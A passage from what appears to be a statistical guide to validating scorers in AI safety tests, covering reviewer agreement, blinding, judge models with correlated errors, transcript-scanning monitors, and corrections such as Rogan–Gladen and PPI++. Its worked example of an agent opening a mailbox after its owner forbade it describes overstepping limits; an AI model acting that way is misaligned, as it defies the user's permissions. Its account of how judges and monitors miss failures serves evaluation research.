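κ = (0.96 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942) = 0.31

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term. It is based on the idea that reviewers guess only on some of the responses, and it makes chance agreement small when nearly all the labels are the same. For two categories, with π as the average share of failures,

pₑ = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058) = 0.96

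A report could therefore describe the same labels as showing poor or nearly perfect agreement, and both calculations would be correct. Kappa is low because the reviewers rarely agree on which responses are failures, and AC1 is high because they agree on nearly all the passes.

Neither kappa nor AC1 is enough for a safety test. Kappa here depends on one or two responses. If reviewer B had also failed one of the two responses that only A failed, kappa would be 0.56. If B had instead passed the one response that both failed, kappa would be slightly below zero. AC1 would stay between 0.94 and 0.97 in all these cases, including the one in which the reviewers agree on no failures.

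It is better to publish the four counts in the table, because readers can compute any agreement statistic from them. Two percentages summarize the counts more clearly than kappa does. Agreement on failures is twice the number of responses that both reviewers labeled failures, divided by the total number of failure labels they gave, here 2/6, or 33%. The same calculation for passes gives 190/194, or 98%. The tester should use the first-round labels and report these figures for each model and condition, since reviewers may find one model's responses harder to judge.

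The counts also depend on how the tester drew the sample. If half of the 100 responses were clear failures and the reviewers still disagreed on two each way, raw agreement would again be 96%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.92. A review that deliberately includes many responses marked as failures can produce a much higher kappa than a random sample of the same test. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right, because two reviewers who know too little chemistry to see that a recipe would work can agree on every response and make the same mistakes.

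### Merging categories that reviewers can't tell apart

Reviewers often agree less when the rubric has many categories. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a program that plays a witness so that lawyers can practice questioning. In one test, the program played a cooperative witness who was pressed to accept personal blame. A judge model sorted the replies into five categories, from full admission to direct refusal, and the authors labelled a sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

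They measured agreement with PABAK, a variant of kappa that treats all k categories as equally likely by chance:

PABAK = (pₒ − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) was 0.311 for the five categories, which corresponds to 45% raw agreement. The team had decided not to base quantitative claims on anything below 0.60, so it merged the categories into two, full admission and everything else. PABAK then rose to 0.837, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.911.

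Merging the categories suits the claim, which is only that the witness doesn't fully accept the blame. The team makes no claim about how often witnesses refuse politely, which would have needed the finer categories. But merging categories can't lower raw agreement, because it removes all disagreements between them and adds none. A tester who tries several mergers and reports the one with the best agreement is selecting a favorable result. The safest course is to write the merger into the rubric beforehand as a fallback.

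A high agreement score after merging can also hide a complete failure to agree on the rare category. The judge passed 297 of 300 witnesses for avoiding a full admission and staying in character. The authors labeled a sample of 48 themselves and found six failures. The published agreement for this pass mark (PABAK 0.750) means that the judge and the authors agreed on 42 of the 48, and the paper describes the six failures as disputed, so the judge must have passed all 48. AC1 is high, at 0.858, but Cohen's kappa is exactly zero because the judge caught none of the six failures.

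Vetticaden and colleagues checked the six disputed cases against the written rule and agreed with the judge each time. They may be right, and they left the original labels in the agreement figures. But they apparently rechecked only the cases where a person was stricter than the judge, so the check could only make the judge look more accurate. Readers should see the judge's 99% pass rate beside the 88% that people gave on the sample.

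### When people disagree about what is unsafe

Adjudicating a disagreement means assuming that there is a correct label to find. This is reasonable if one reviewer overlooked a paragraph, or if an expert can check whether the steps in a response would work, but less reasonable when careful people understand the same text and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

Suppose 60% of suitable reviewers would call the general account of password theft a failure. A majority vote of three reviewers would still label it a pass 35% of the time, so the reference label depends heavily on who is on the panel. With eleven reviewers, that figure only falls to about 25%. A larger panel estimates the 60% share more precisely, but a pass-or-fail label doesn't record the share.

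The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers ran simulations like those of Homan and colleagues, based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few to compare models reproducibly, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

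The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the metric. Using many items with a few raters each works best for measuring agreement with the majority label, while using fewer items with many more raters each is better for comparing the whole spread of opinion.

Even these numbers may be too low, because one person usually labels many items. A strict rater is strict on all of them, so the labels are not independent. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item for a metric based on the average size of the error rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety dataset DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

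*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite for ranking systems by quality. With a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Repeated runs involve the same trade-off between items and repetitions.

These results suggest that it is better to check a scorer on many responses with few reviewers each, as long as the rubric settles most cases. A second reviewer is still worth having on at least a random part of the sample, because the tester can't measure how often reviewers are unreliable from single labels. The tester can then send any responses the two reviewers disagree on to a panel of ten or more. Some disagreements will come from a reviewer's mistake, so the panel also has to work blind.

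When reviewers disagree about some responses, the failure rate can be reported as a range. In the email test, nearly all reviewers might call 25 of the 1,000 responses failures, a majority might call 40 failures, and at least a fifth might call 70 failures. The failure rate is then 2.5%, 4% or 7%, depending on how much agreement the tester requires. A developer who wants to avoid responses that even a sizeable minority finds harmful should use the 7% figure. These figures also depend on who the reviewers are, since security engineers may judge the responses differently from people who have had their accounts hacked.

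### When the style gives the model away

A reviewer who reads model output every day may recognise a model even when its name has been removed, because models differ in how they open a refusal, how long their answers are and how they format lists. The legal study gives an idea of how much experience matters. Three lawyers compared real testimony with simulated testimony, without knowing which was which, and either chose the more plausible or answered "tie" or "neither". An associate chose the real testimony in 10 of 50 cases and a senior litigator in 14 of 49. The third lawyer, who had an engineering background and had worked on legal simulations, chose it in 45 of 50 and called the other five ties.

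This evidence comes from one reviewer, and telling a machine from a person may be easier than telling two models apart. But a developer would naturally choose its own staff for a safety review, and they know the models best. Reviewers who understand the harm in question but rarely use the models under test are easier to blind, though there are fewer of them to choose from.

Rewriting every response in one plain style would better hide which model wrote it, but could also change what the reviewers are supposed to judge. A rewrite might drop the step that makes instructions work, or turn a vague hint into clear advice. The tester can safely replace a model's mention of its own name with a neutral word. Before making most other changes, the tester would need to check that they don't alter the verdict.

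The request can also reveal the condition. If half of the email requests are wrapped in a jailbreak, reviewers who see the full prompt know which condition each response came from. To prevent this, the tester can show reviewers only the underlying request, which is enough to judge whether the response helps with it. If the response makes no sense without the rest of the prompt, the tester has to show the full prompt and report that the reviewers knew the condition.

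The tester can check whether the blinding worked by asking reviewers, after they submit their labels, to guess which model wrote each response. Suppose there are two versions and the reviewers guess correctly for 130 of 200 responses. Random guessing would get about 100 right, and the result is more than four standard errors above that, so the reviewers could partly tell the versions apart. The guesses can't be used to correct the labels, because a reviewer who expects the new version to be safer will tend to attribute refusals to it. A second pair of reviewers who are less familiar with the models can label the same responses. If the gap between the versions shrinks, the first pair's expectations may have contributed to it.

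## Can another model do the reviewing?

A model can read thousands of responses in the time a person needs for a few dozen. How much evidence a tester needs before relying on the model depends on which job the model does.

| Job | What the model does | Most harmful mistake | Evidence the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Points a human reader to passages that may show a failure | It skips a failure, and nobody reads that passage | People read some transcripts in full, including ones in which the model found nothing |
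| Second reviewer | Gives a verdict without seeing the scorer's, and people settle the disagreements | It makes the same mistake as the scorer, so nobody looks | Human labels for a sample of the responses on which model and scorer agree |
| Replacement | Supplies the reference label itself | Any mistake, because it goes straight into the result | Sensitivity and specificity against human labels, for each tested model and condition |

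A finder's false alarms cost only reading time, because a person still makes the decision. A replacement has no such safeguard.

### Audits of 20 and 81 outputs

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, used a model as a second reviewer. The study asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make scrambled JavaScript code readable. The code contained misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart, and a pattern-based scorer searched the restored code for them. To check the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for two of these names in 20 responses without seeing the scorer's results. Haiku and the scorer agreed on 17 responses. In the other three, Haiku found "attraction" in the code and the scorer did not.

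Guzmán Lorenzo's conclusion that the scorer undercounts is plausible, but the check used no human labels, so it shows only that either Haiku or the scorer was wrong in each of the three cases. A person could have settled the three cases in minutes by looking for the word.

Agreement on 17 of 20 responses gives a 95% Wilson interval from 64% to 95%. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Even with no overcounts in the sample, the scorer could be overcounting in up to 14% of responses. A sample of 20 can expose a common fault. If a scorer is wrong on 15% of responses, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of its errors.

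Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also used human labels in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They studied Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating themselves when they write long lists, and they counted these loops with a rule-based detector. To check the detector, human reviewers judged 81 outputs without seeing its results. The first two judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third settled the other 12. The final labels marked 44 of the 81 outputs as repetitive.

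A fresh instance of GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the same texts without seeing any earlier labels. It matched the final human labels on 75 of the 81, with a kappa of 0.852. The initial human judgments did equally well on average, since each of the 12 disagreements ended with one of the two judgments overruled. (The comparison favors the people, because their judgments helped to determine the final labels.)

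By this measure the model looks like a good replacement for a human reviewer. But it gives a much more favorable picture of the detector:

| | Human labels as reference | GPT-5.6 Sol as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive outputs | 44 | 40 |
| Repetitive outputs that the detector missed | 8 (18%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| False alarms by the detector | 5 | 4 |

These counts imply that GPT-5.6 Sol missed five repetitive outputs, all of which were among the eight that the detector missed. If the misses were unrelated, this would happen about once in 20,000 times. The model's only false alarm was also one of the detector's. As a second reviewer, the model would have exposed only three of the detector's eight misses.

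All eight contained repeated blocks that were too long or too varied for the detector's rules. They may be hard cases for any reader, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Lazaridis and colleagues call the model's review a "sensitivity check" and keep the human labels as their main reference, which seems right.

A sample of 81 is also small for estimating what share of failures a reviewer catches. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 39 of the 44 repetitive outputs, or 89%, with an interval from 76% to 95%. The interval would be even wider if failures had not made up more than half of the sample. In the email test, where 4% of responses are true failures, 81 randomly chosen responses would include about three.

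### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss the same failure 1% of the time. If their errors coincide completely, both miss it 10% of the time. In between, with a miss rate of q for each and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

share missed by both = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

In the email test, the scorer missed 4 of the 40 true failures. An independent second reviewer with the same sensitivity would catch 3.6 of those 4 on average. If the two reviewers' misses were correlated at ρ = 0.56, both would miss 6% of the true failures, or 2.4 of the 40, so the second reviewer would catch only 1.6 of the 4.

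The value 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often judge models make the same errors. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the team compared its choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges.

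Choosing reviewers from different developers may not help much. On RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shops. The correlation there was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

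The effective sample size formula gives the number of independent votes a panel is worth when judges take the place of repeated runs. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* are worth about 2.6 votes, and the three leading models in the RewardBench comparison are worth about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found about 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

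Kohli also found that the panel did no better than its best member, and that more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform each of its judges, so panels can be useful. But a tester shouldn't report nine matching verdicts as if nine people had checked the response separately.

Adding less similar judges makes a panel's votes more independent but sometimes makes the panel less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes on RewardBench doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly above the 90% for the six but below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

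These correlations come from product labels, questions about sentences and choices between two responses. They may differ when judges look for harmful responses, so a tester has to measure them on the test being scored. That requires human labels, including for responses on which all the judges agree.

A reviewer may also favor its own outputs or those of a related model, which Gautam and colleagues list as a known bias of judge models. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the same developer, though there is little room for favoritism in checking whether a word appears in some code, and much more in judging whether a response gives "real help".

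To measure this bias, the tester can have models A and B each review responses from both models, then compare the verdicts with human labels. Suppose reviewer A misses 20% of A's failures and 10% of B's, while reviewer B misses 15% of each. Reviewer B's equal miss rates indicate that A's failures are no harder to spot, so reviewer A's extra misses suggest that it is lenient towards its own responses. If both reviewers missed more of A's failures than of B's, the more likely explanation would be that A's failures are harder to spot. Measuring the miss rates this precisely would take hundreds of failures from each model.

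### Validation without human labels

Sometimes a tester has no reference labels at all. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between models when no suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. They argue that a scoring tool can still support comparisons between models if it passes three checks:

1. It responds to a known difference in safety.
2. Its scores depend more on the tested model than on the models that do the testing.
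3. Its scores are stable when the test is repeated.

For the known difference, they compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models with copies altered to remove refusals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores as safer than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two versions, and 1 means they separate them completely. With the largest local model as auditor and judge, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1 for all three model sizes, based on ten runs of each version.

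To see what affects the scores, the team varied the tested model, the auditor and the judge, and calculated partial η² for each. This is the share of the variance a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by the other factors, so the shares can add up to more than 1. The tested model had the largest share at 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25. When the team added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the tested model's share fell to about 0.46 and the auditor's rose to about 0.39. GPT-5 was such a strong auditor that even the ordinary models got low scores, which hid the differences between them.

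The check on repeated runs, described earlier, is the weakest of the three, because part of the apparent stability follows from the method.

A tool that fails any of these checks is unsuitable for comparing models, but a bad scorer can pass them all. The main difference between the altered models and the ordinary ones is that the altered models no longer refuse, so a keyword rule that counts refusals would probably separate them very well. Its verdicts would depend on the tested model and would be fairly stable, since the rule has no randomness. Yet it would mark a response as safe if it contained a refusal followed by working instructions. A judge model that consistently misses harm in stories could also pass the checks.

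The difference between a normal model and one with its refusals removed is also much larger than most differences a tester wants to detect, so a tool that can tell those two apart may still miss a small change between two versions of a normal model. Because no one knows the true verdicts, the checks can't show what share of failures the scorer misses.

Gautam and colleagues compared smaller judges with GPT-5. Among the cases that GPT-5 rated as critical or high in severity, the smallest judge rated 44% as low or as passes. The two largest local judges each did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated the cases again. This rules out the smallest judge for serious use, but the comparison counts any mistake that the larger judges share with GPT-5 as agreement.

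The team does not claim to have shown that the scores reflect real-world safety, and proposes testing the checks against human judgment and deliberately bad scorers. Until someone runs those tests, the three checks are best used to reject bad tools before paying for human review.

### The alternative annotator test

Where human labels are available, a tester can ask whether a model is good enough to replace one of the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal procedure:

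1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The tester leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. The one with more agreement gets a point, and in a tie both do.
3. A significance test checks whether the model's share of points exceeds the person's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. The authors use 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
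4. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. The test has an advantage over a fixed accuracy threshold because it compares the model's performance with people's on the same task.

In its basic form, though, it does not suit rare failures. Suppose three reviewers label 100 responses from the email test and agree that 4 are failures, while a judge labels every response a success. The judge ties with the left-out person on 96 responses and loses on 4, so it gets 96% of the possible points and the person gets 100%. The gap of 4 percentage points is significantly smaller than the strictest margin, 10 percentage points (p ≈ 0.002), so the judge passes the test without recognizing a single failure.

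Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and something close to it occurred in their data. People gave summaries the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model with similarly lopsided ratings, and it passed on consistency. Yet across all the aspects of the summaries, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's ratings.

They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its label is. In the email example, each failure gets a weight of 25 and each pass about 1.04, so the 4 failures count as much as the 96 passes. The useless judge now trails by 50 points and fails the test. But the result depends almost entirely on four responses, and the effective sample size drops from 100 to about 15. A judge that catches three of the four failures and makes no other mistakes also fails, even with the widest margin. A judge that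 catches all four failures passes the test, although its true sensitivity could be as low as 47%.

To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 90% of failures, the tester needs 29 true failures with no misses (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At a failure rate of 4%, finding that many takes about 725 randomly chosen responses. The tester needs fewer responses if they sample the marked ones more heavily, as in the human review.

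*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that no longer requires the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Because the agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance, the judge that passes everything no longer benefits from the many easy passes. In the email example, that judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49 and fail.

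Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On the chatbot-safety dataset DICES, replacing a person with a model lowered agreement for 10 of 11 models. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 setups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

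They found that about 100 items are often enough, but tasks with only two possible labels need more. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because below 0.1 even random labels can pass. Chance-corrected agreement can easily be that low when failures are rare.

Both tests use people's shared judgment as the standard, so a model that makes the same mistakes as they do passes. A model can also pass if it agrees with the majority but misses certain responses that a smaller group finds harmful. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose view matters. A tester who compares two models should also run the test separately on each model's responses.

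### Long agent transcripts

An agent's run can fill hundreds of pages, and reading is then the slowest part of the review. Suppose each of 1,000 transcripts has 50,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work. If a model picks out five passages of 300 words from each transcript, that person could read them all in 100 hours.

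A finder is most useful here. Petri, for example, is designed to surface behavior for people to review. According to Gautam and colleagues, its developers caution that its scores are more informative for comparisons than as absolute measures.

The time saved depends on how often the finder misses failures, and measuring that takes many hours. Suppose people read the passages the finder selected from 1,000 transcripts and find failures in 60 of the transcripts. If a reviewer then reads 59 of the other 940 in full and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share with a missed failure is 5%. At that bound, 47 of the 940 would contain a missed failure. Reading the 59 transcripts takes nearly 200 hours, twice as long as reading all the selected passages.

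Testing the finder with planted failures takes less work. The tester inserts known failures into 50 transcripts and counts how many the finder selects. If it selects 45, its estimated sensitivity for this kind of failure is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. The result applies only to failures like the planted ones. Real failures may be less obvious, so the test is better for identifying a poor finder than for confirming that a finder is good.

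Errors also accumulate over a long text. If the model checks a transcript in 100 separate pieces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, 63% of harmless transcripts will have at least one false alarm. Checking in pieces can also miss a failure that no single piece shows. For example, a mailbox's owner might tell an agent in step 3 not to read her mail, and the agent might open the mailbox in step 12. Step 12 looks harmless on its own because the owner could have asked for it. To catch the failure, a finder has to receive both steps together, or at least a record of the permissions the user gave.

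People who see only the selected passages may also judge them differently from people who read the whole transcript, as happened with the cropped outputs in Wang and Sang's review. The tester can reduce this risk by giving reviewers the full transcript, mixing in randomly chosen passages, and hiding the finder's reasons for its selections until reviewers have recorded their verdicts. The random passages also provide a rough check on what the finder misses, though they will rarely contain a failure if failures are confined to a few steps.

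## How should scorer errors change the reported failure rate?

A tester can use a sample of human labels to estimate how often the scorer is wrong, then correct the failure rate. The standard correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

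### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The responses that a scorer marks are a mixture of true failures that it caught and true passes that it marked by mistake. If θ is the true failure rate,

marked rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (marked rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the tester in the email example estimates from human labels that the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The 6% of marked responses then become

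(0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.87 = 3.4%

Of the 60 marks, about 31 would be true failures and 29 false alarms, and the scorer would have missed 3 or 4 more failures.

False alarms raise the marked rate and missed failures lower it. With this scorer, the two errors cancel when the true failure rate is 23%. At lower true rates, the marked rate is too high, so a fairly safe model looks worse than it is.

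When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity, because nearly all the responses are passes. In the example, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the corrected rate from 3.4% to 4.5%, while lowering only the specificity, from 97% to 95%, reduces the corrected rate from 3.4% to 1.2%.

### What a negative estimate means

If the scorer had marked only 2% of the responses as failures, the corrected rate would be −0.01/0.87, or −1.1%. A scorer with 97% specificity should mark about 3% of the responses even if the model never fails, so a negative result means that something in the calculation must be wrong.

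A negative estimate can arise by chance. A model that never fails would get 20 or fewer marks in 1,000 independent runs about 3% of the time. The specificity estimate may also be too low because it rests on few labels or because the labelled responses were harder to score than those in the test. A tester who gets a negative estimate should report zero and an upper limit, since the result doesn't prove that the model never fails. For instance, if the specificity could be as high as 99.4%, the failure rate could be 1.6% with the same 2% of runs marked.

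In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) got negative rates from real data. Ravikumar asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often they named something that was not in the catalog. A judge model checked each title, and one person labelled 201 of them. For films, the judge marked between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommendations as not in the catalog. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four models had rates below zero.

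Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled films that were really outside the catalog, and calls the correction unusable there. The paper's other figures suggest that the cause was a single error by the judge. They imply that the person labelled 43 film titles, 40 of them in the catalog, and that the judge wrongly rejected one of those 40. That gives a false-failure rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the raw failure rate of three of the models. Having only three missing films is a separate problem, because the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 37% even though it recognized all three.

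The correction worked better for toys, where the sample had plenty of titles both inside and outside the catalog. It widened the range across the four models from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%.

### How uncertain the correction is

Suppose the 97% specificity in the email test comes from 100 labelled passes, 3 of which the scorer marked as failures. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-failure rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The corrected failure rate is 6.0% if the false-failure rate is 0.6%, and negative, so set to 0, if it is 8.5%. Uncertainty about the specificity alone therefore leaves a range from 0 to about 6% for the corrected failure rate.

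A full interval also has to include chance in the runs and uncertainty about the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues use the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the marked rate in n runs, Sp is the specificity estimated from m₀ labelled passes, and Se is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ labelled failures. The interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. To make it more reliable in small samples, they add one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, make a similar change to the marked rate, and shift the center slightly. They cut off anything below 0 or above 100%.

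If the tester has also labelled 20 true failures, of which the scorer caught 18, the interval for the email test is 0 to 7.4%. About 85% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, 14% from the 1,000 runs and 1% from estimating the sensitivity. Even with unlimited runs, the upper limit would fall only to 6.8%.

Lee and colleagues checked the method with simulated data. Each simulated test had 1,000 responses and 200 labels, and the scorer had error rates of 10% and 30%. They ran 10,000 simulated tests at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the marked rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the two errors nearly cancelled.

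They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between passes and failures. The tester first labels about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aims for

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

In the email test, this comes to 8.6 passes for every failure. With 200 labels, the tester would label 179 passes and 21 failures, and the margin on the corrected rate would be about ±3.3 points. An equal split would give ±4.1 points. Both margins leave out the small-sample adjustments.

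Failures in a safety test are hard to find because someone has to read the responses to identify them. If 4% of responses are failures, finding 21 takes about 525 randomly chosen responses. Reading only the responses that the scorer marked as failures would be quicker, but it would ruin the estimate of how many failures the scorer misses, because the sample would include only failures it caught.

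### Prediction-powered estimation

The human labels also give a failure rate directly if they come from a random sample of responses. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the scorer's marks gives a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone, assuming unlimited automated marks. If the true failure rate is 4% and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 96.6% for the corrected estimate to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

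Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources differently. It starts from the failure rate among the labelled responses and adjusts it if the scorer marks a different share of the main test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The refined version, PPI++, is

estimate = labelled failure rate + λ × (marked rate in the test − marked rate among the labelled responses)

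With λ = 0 the tester ignores the scorer, and with λ = 1 the formula is the original PPI. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For pass or fail marks, with n test responses and m labelled ones, that is

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of marked responses that are failures − share of unmarked responses that are failures)

Suppose the tester makes 210 further runs of the email requests, and people label all the responses. The scorer marks 15 responses as failures. The human labels confirm 9 of these and show one failure among the 195 unmarked responses. The scorer caught 9 of 10 failures and wrongly marked 6 of 200 passes, so its sensitivity is again 90% and its specificity 97%.

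The failure rate in the labelled batch is 10/210, or 4.8%. But the scorer marked 7.1% of this batch as failures, compared with 6.0% of the main test, which suggests the batch happened to contain more failures than usual. With λ = 0.49, PPI++ lowers the estimate by about half that gap, to 4.2%.

The tester can reach the same figure by counting. Of the 1,210 responses, 75 are marked and 1,135 are unmarked. Sixty percent of the marked responses are failures, which gives 45, and about 0.5% of the unmarked ones are failures, which gives 5.8. The total is 50.8 failures, or 4.2% of all responses.

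| Method | Estimate | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 210 labels alone | 4.8% | ±2.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.4% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI | 3.6% | ±2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 4.2% | ±2.0 points |

The margins apply if the runs are independent, the true failure rate is 3.4% and the scorer is as accurate as the labels suggest. Under those assumptions, a tester who used Rogan–Gladen or the original PPI would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the 1,000 automated marks and using only the human labels. With PPI++, the marks add as much precision as about 120 more human labels.

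Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples where the labelled responses are a random part of the test, the original PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the scorer is perfect. They also prove that, for pass or fail marks, no standard estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++. In their simulations, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

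They found a similar pattern in real votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50, as labels. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that Claude won were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the widest interval ruled out almost nothing.

Their simulations didn't include a true rate below 10% or a scorer with sensitivity or specificity above 80%, so they are weaker evidence about rare failures. PPI++ can break down when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 4% and the tester labels 50 random responses, the sample has a 13% chance of containing no failures. PPI++ then estimates a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, as the normal interval does when no run fails.

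### When the failure rate changes

PPI and PPI++ also assume that failures are as common among the labelled responses as in the test. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the scorer's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with a true failure rate of 50% and varied the rate among the labelled responses from 25% to 75%. This biased the original PPI but not Rogan–Gladen.

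Suppose the tester reuses the 210 labels for a new version of the model that fails 10% of the time, and the scorer's error rates haven't changed. The scorer will mark about 11.7% of the new responses as failures. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 10%, and the original PPI gives 9.3%. PPI++ with the same λ gives 7.0%, which is almost a third too low, even though it was the most precise method for the old version.

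PPI++ is the better choice when the tester can label a new random sample of responses from every test. When the labels come from an older test, Rogan–Gladen is safer, but only if the scorer makes errors at the same rates on the new responses.

### One calibration set for several models

Labelling one model's responses to estimate the scorer's error rates, then reusing those rates for other models, saves money. But if the error rates differ between models, the corrected failure rates will be biased. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the correction can enlarge this bias because it divides by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the bias grows as J falls.

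Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two judge models to mark each answer right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows estimates of that difference with 95% intervals. "Shared" means that the error rates for both models came from one calibration set.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
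|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

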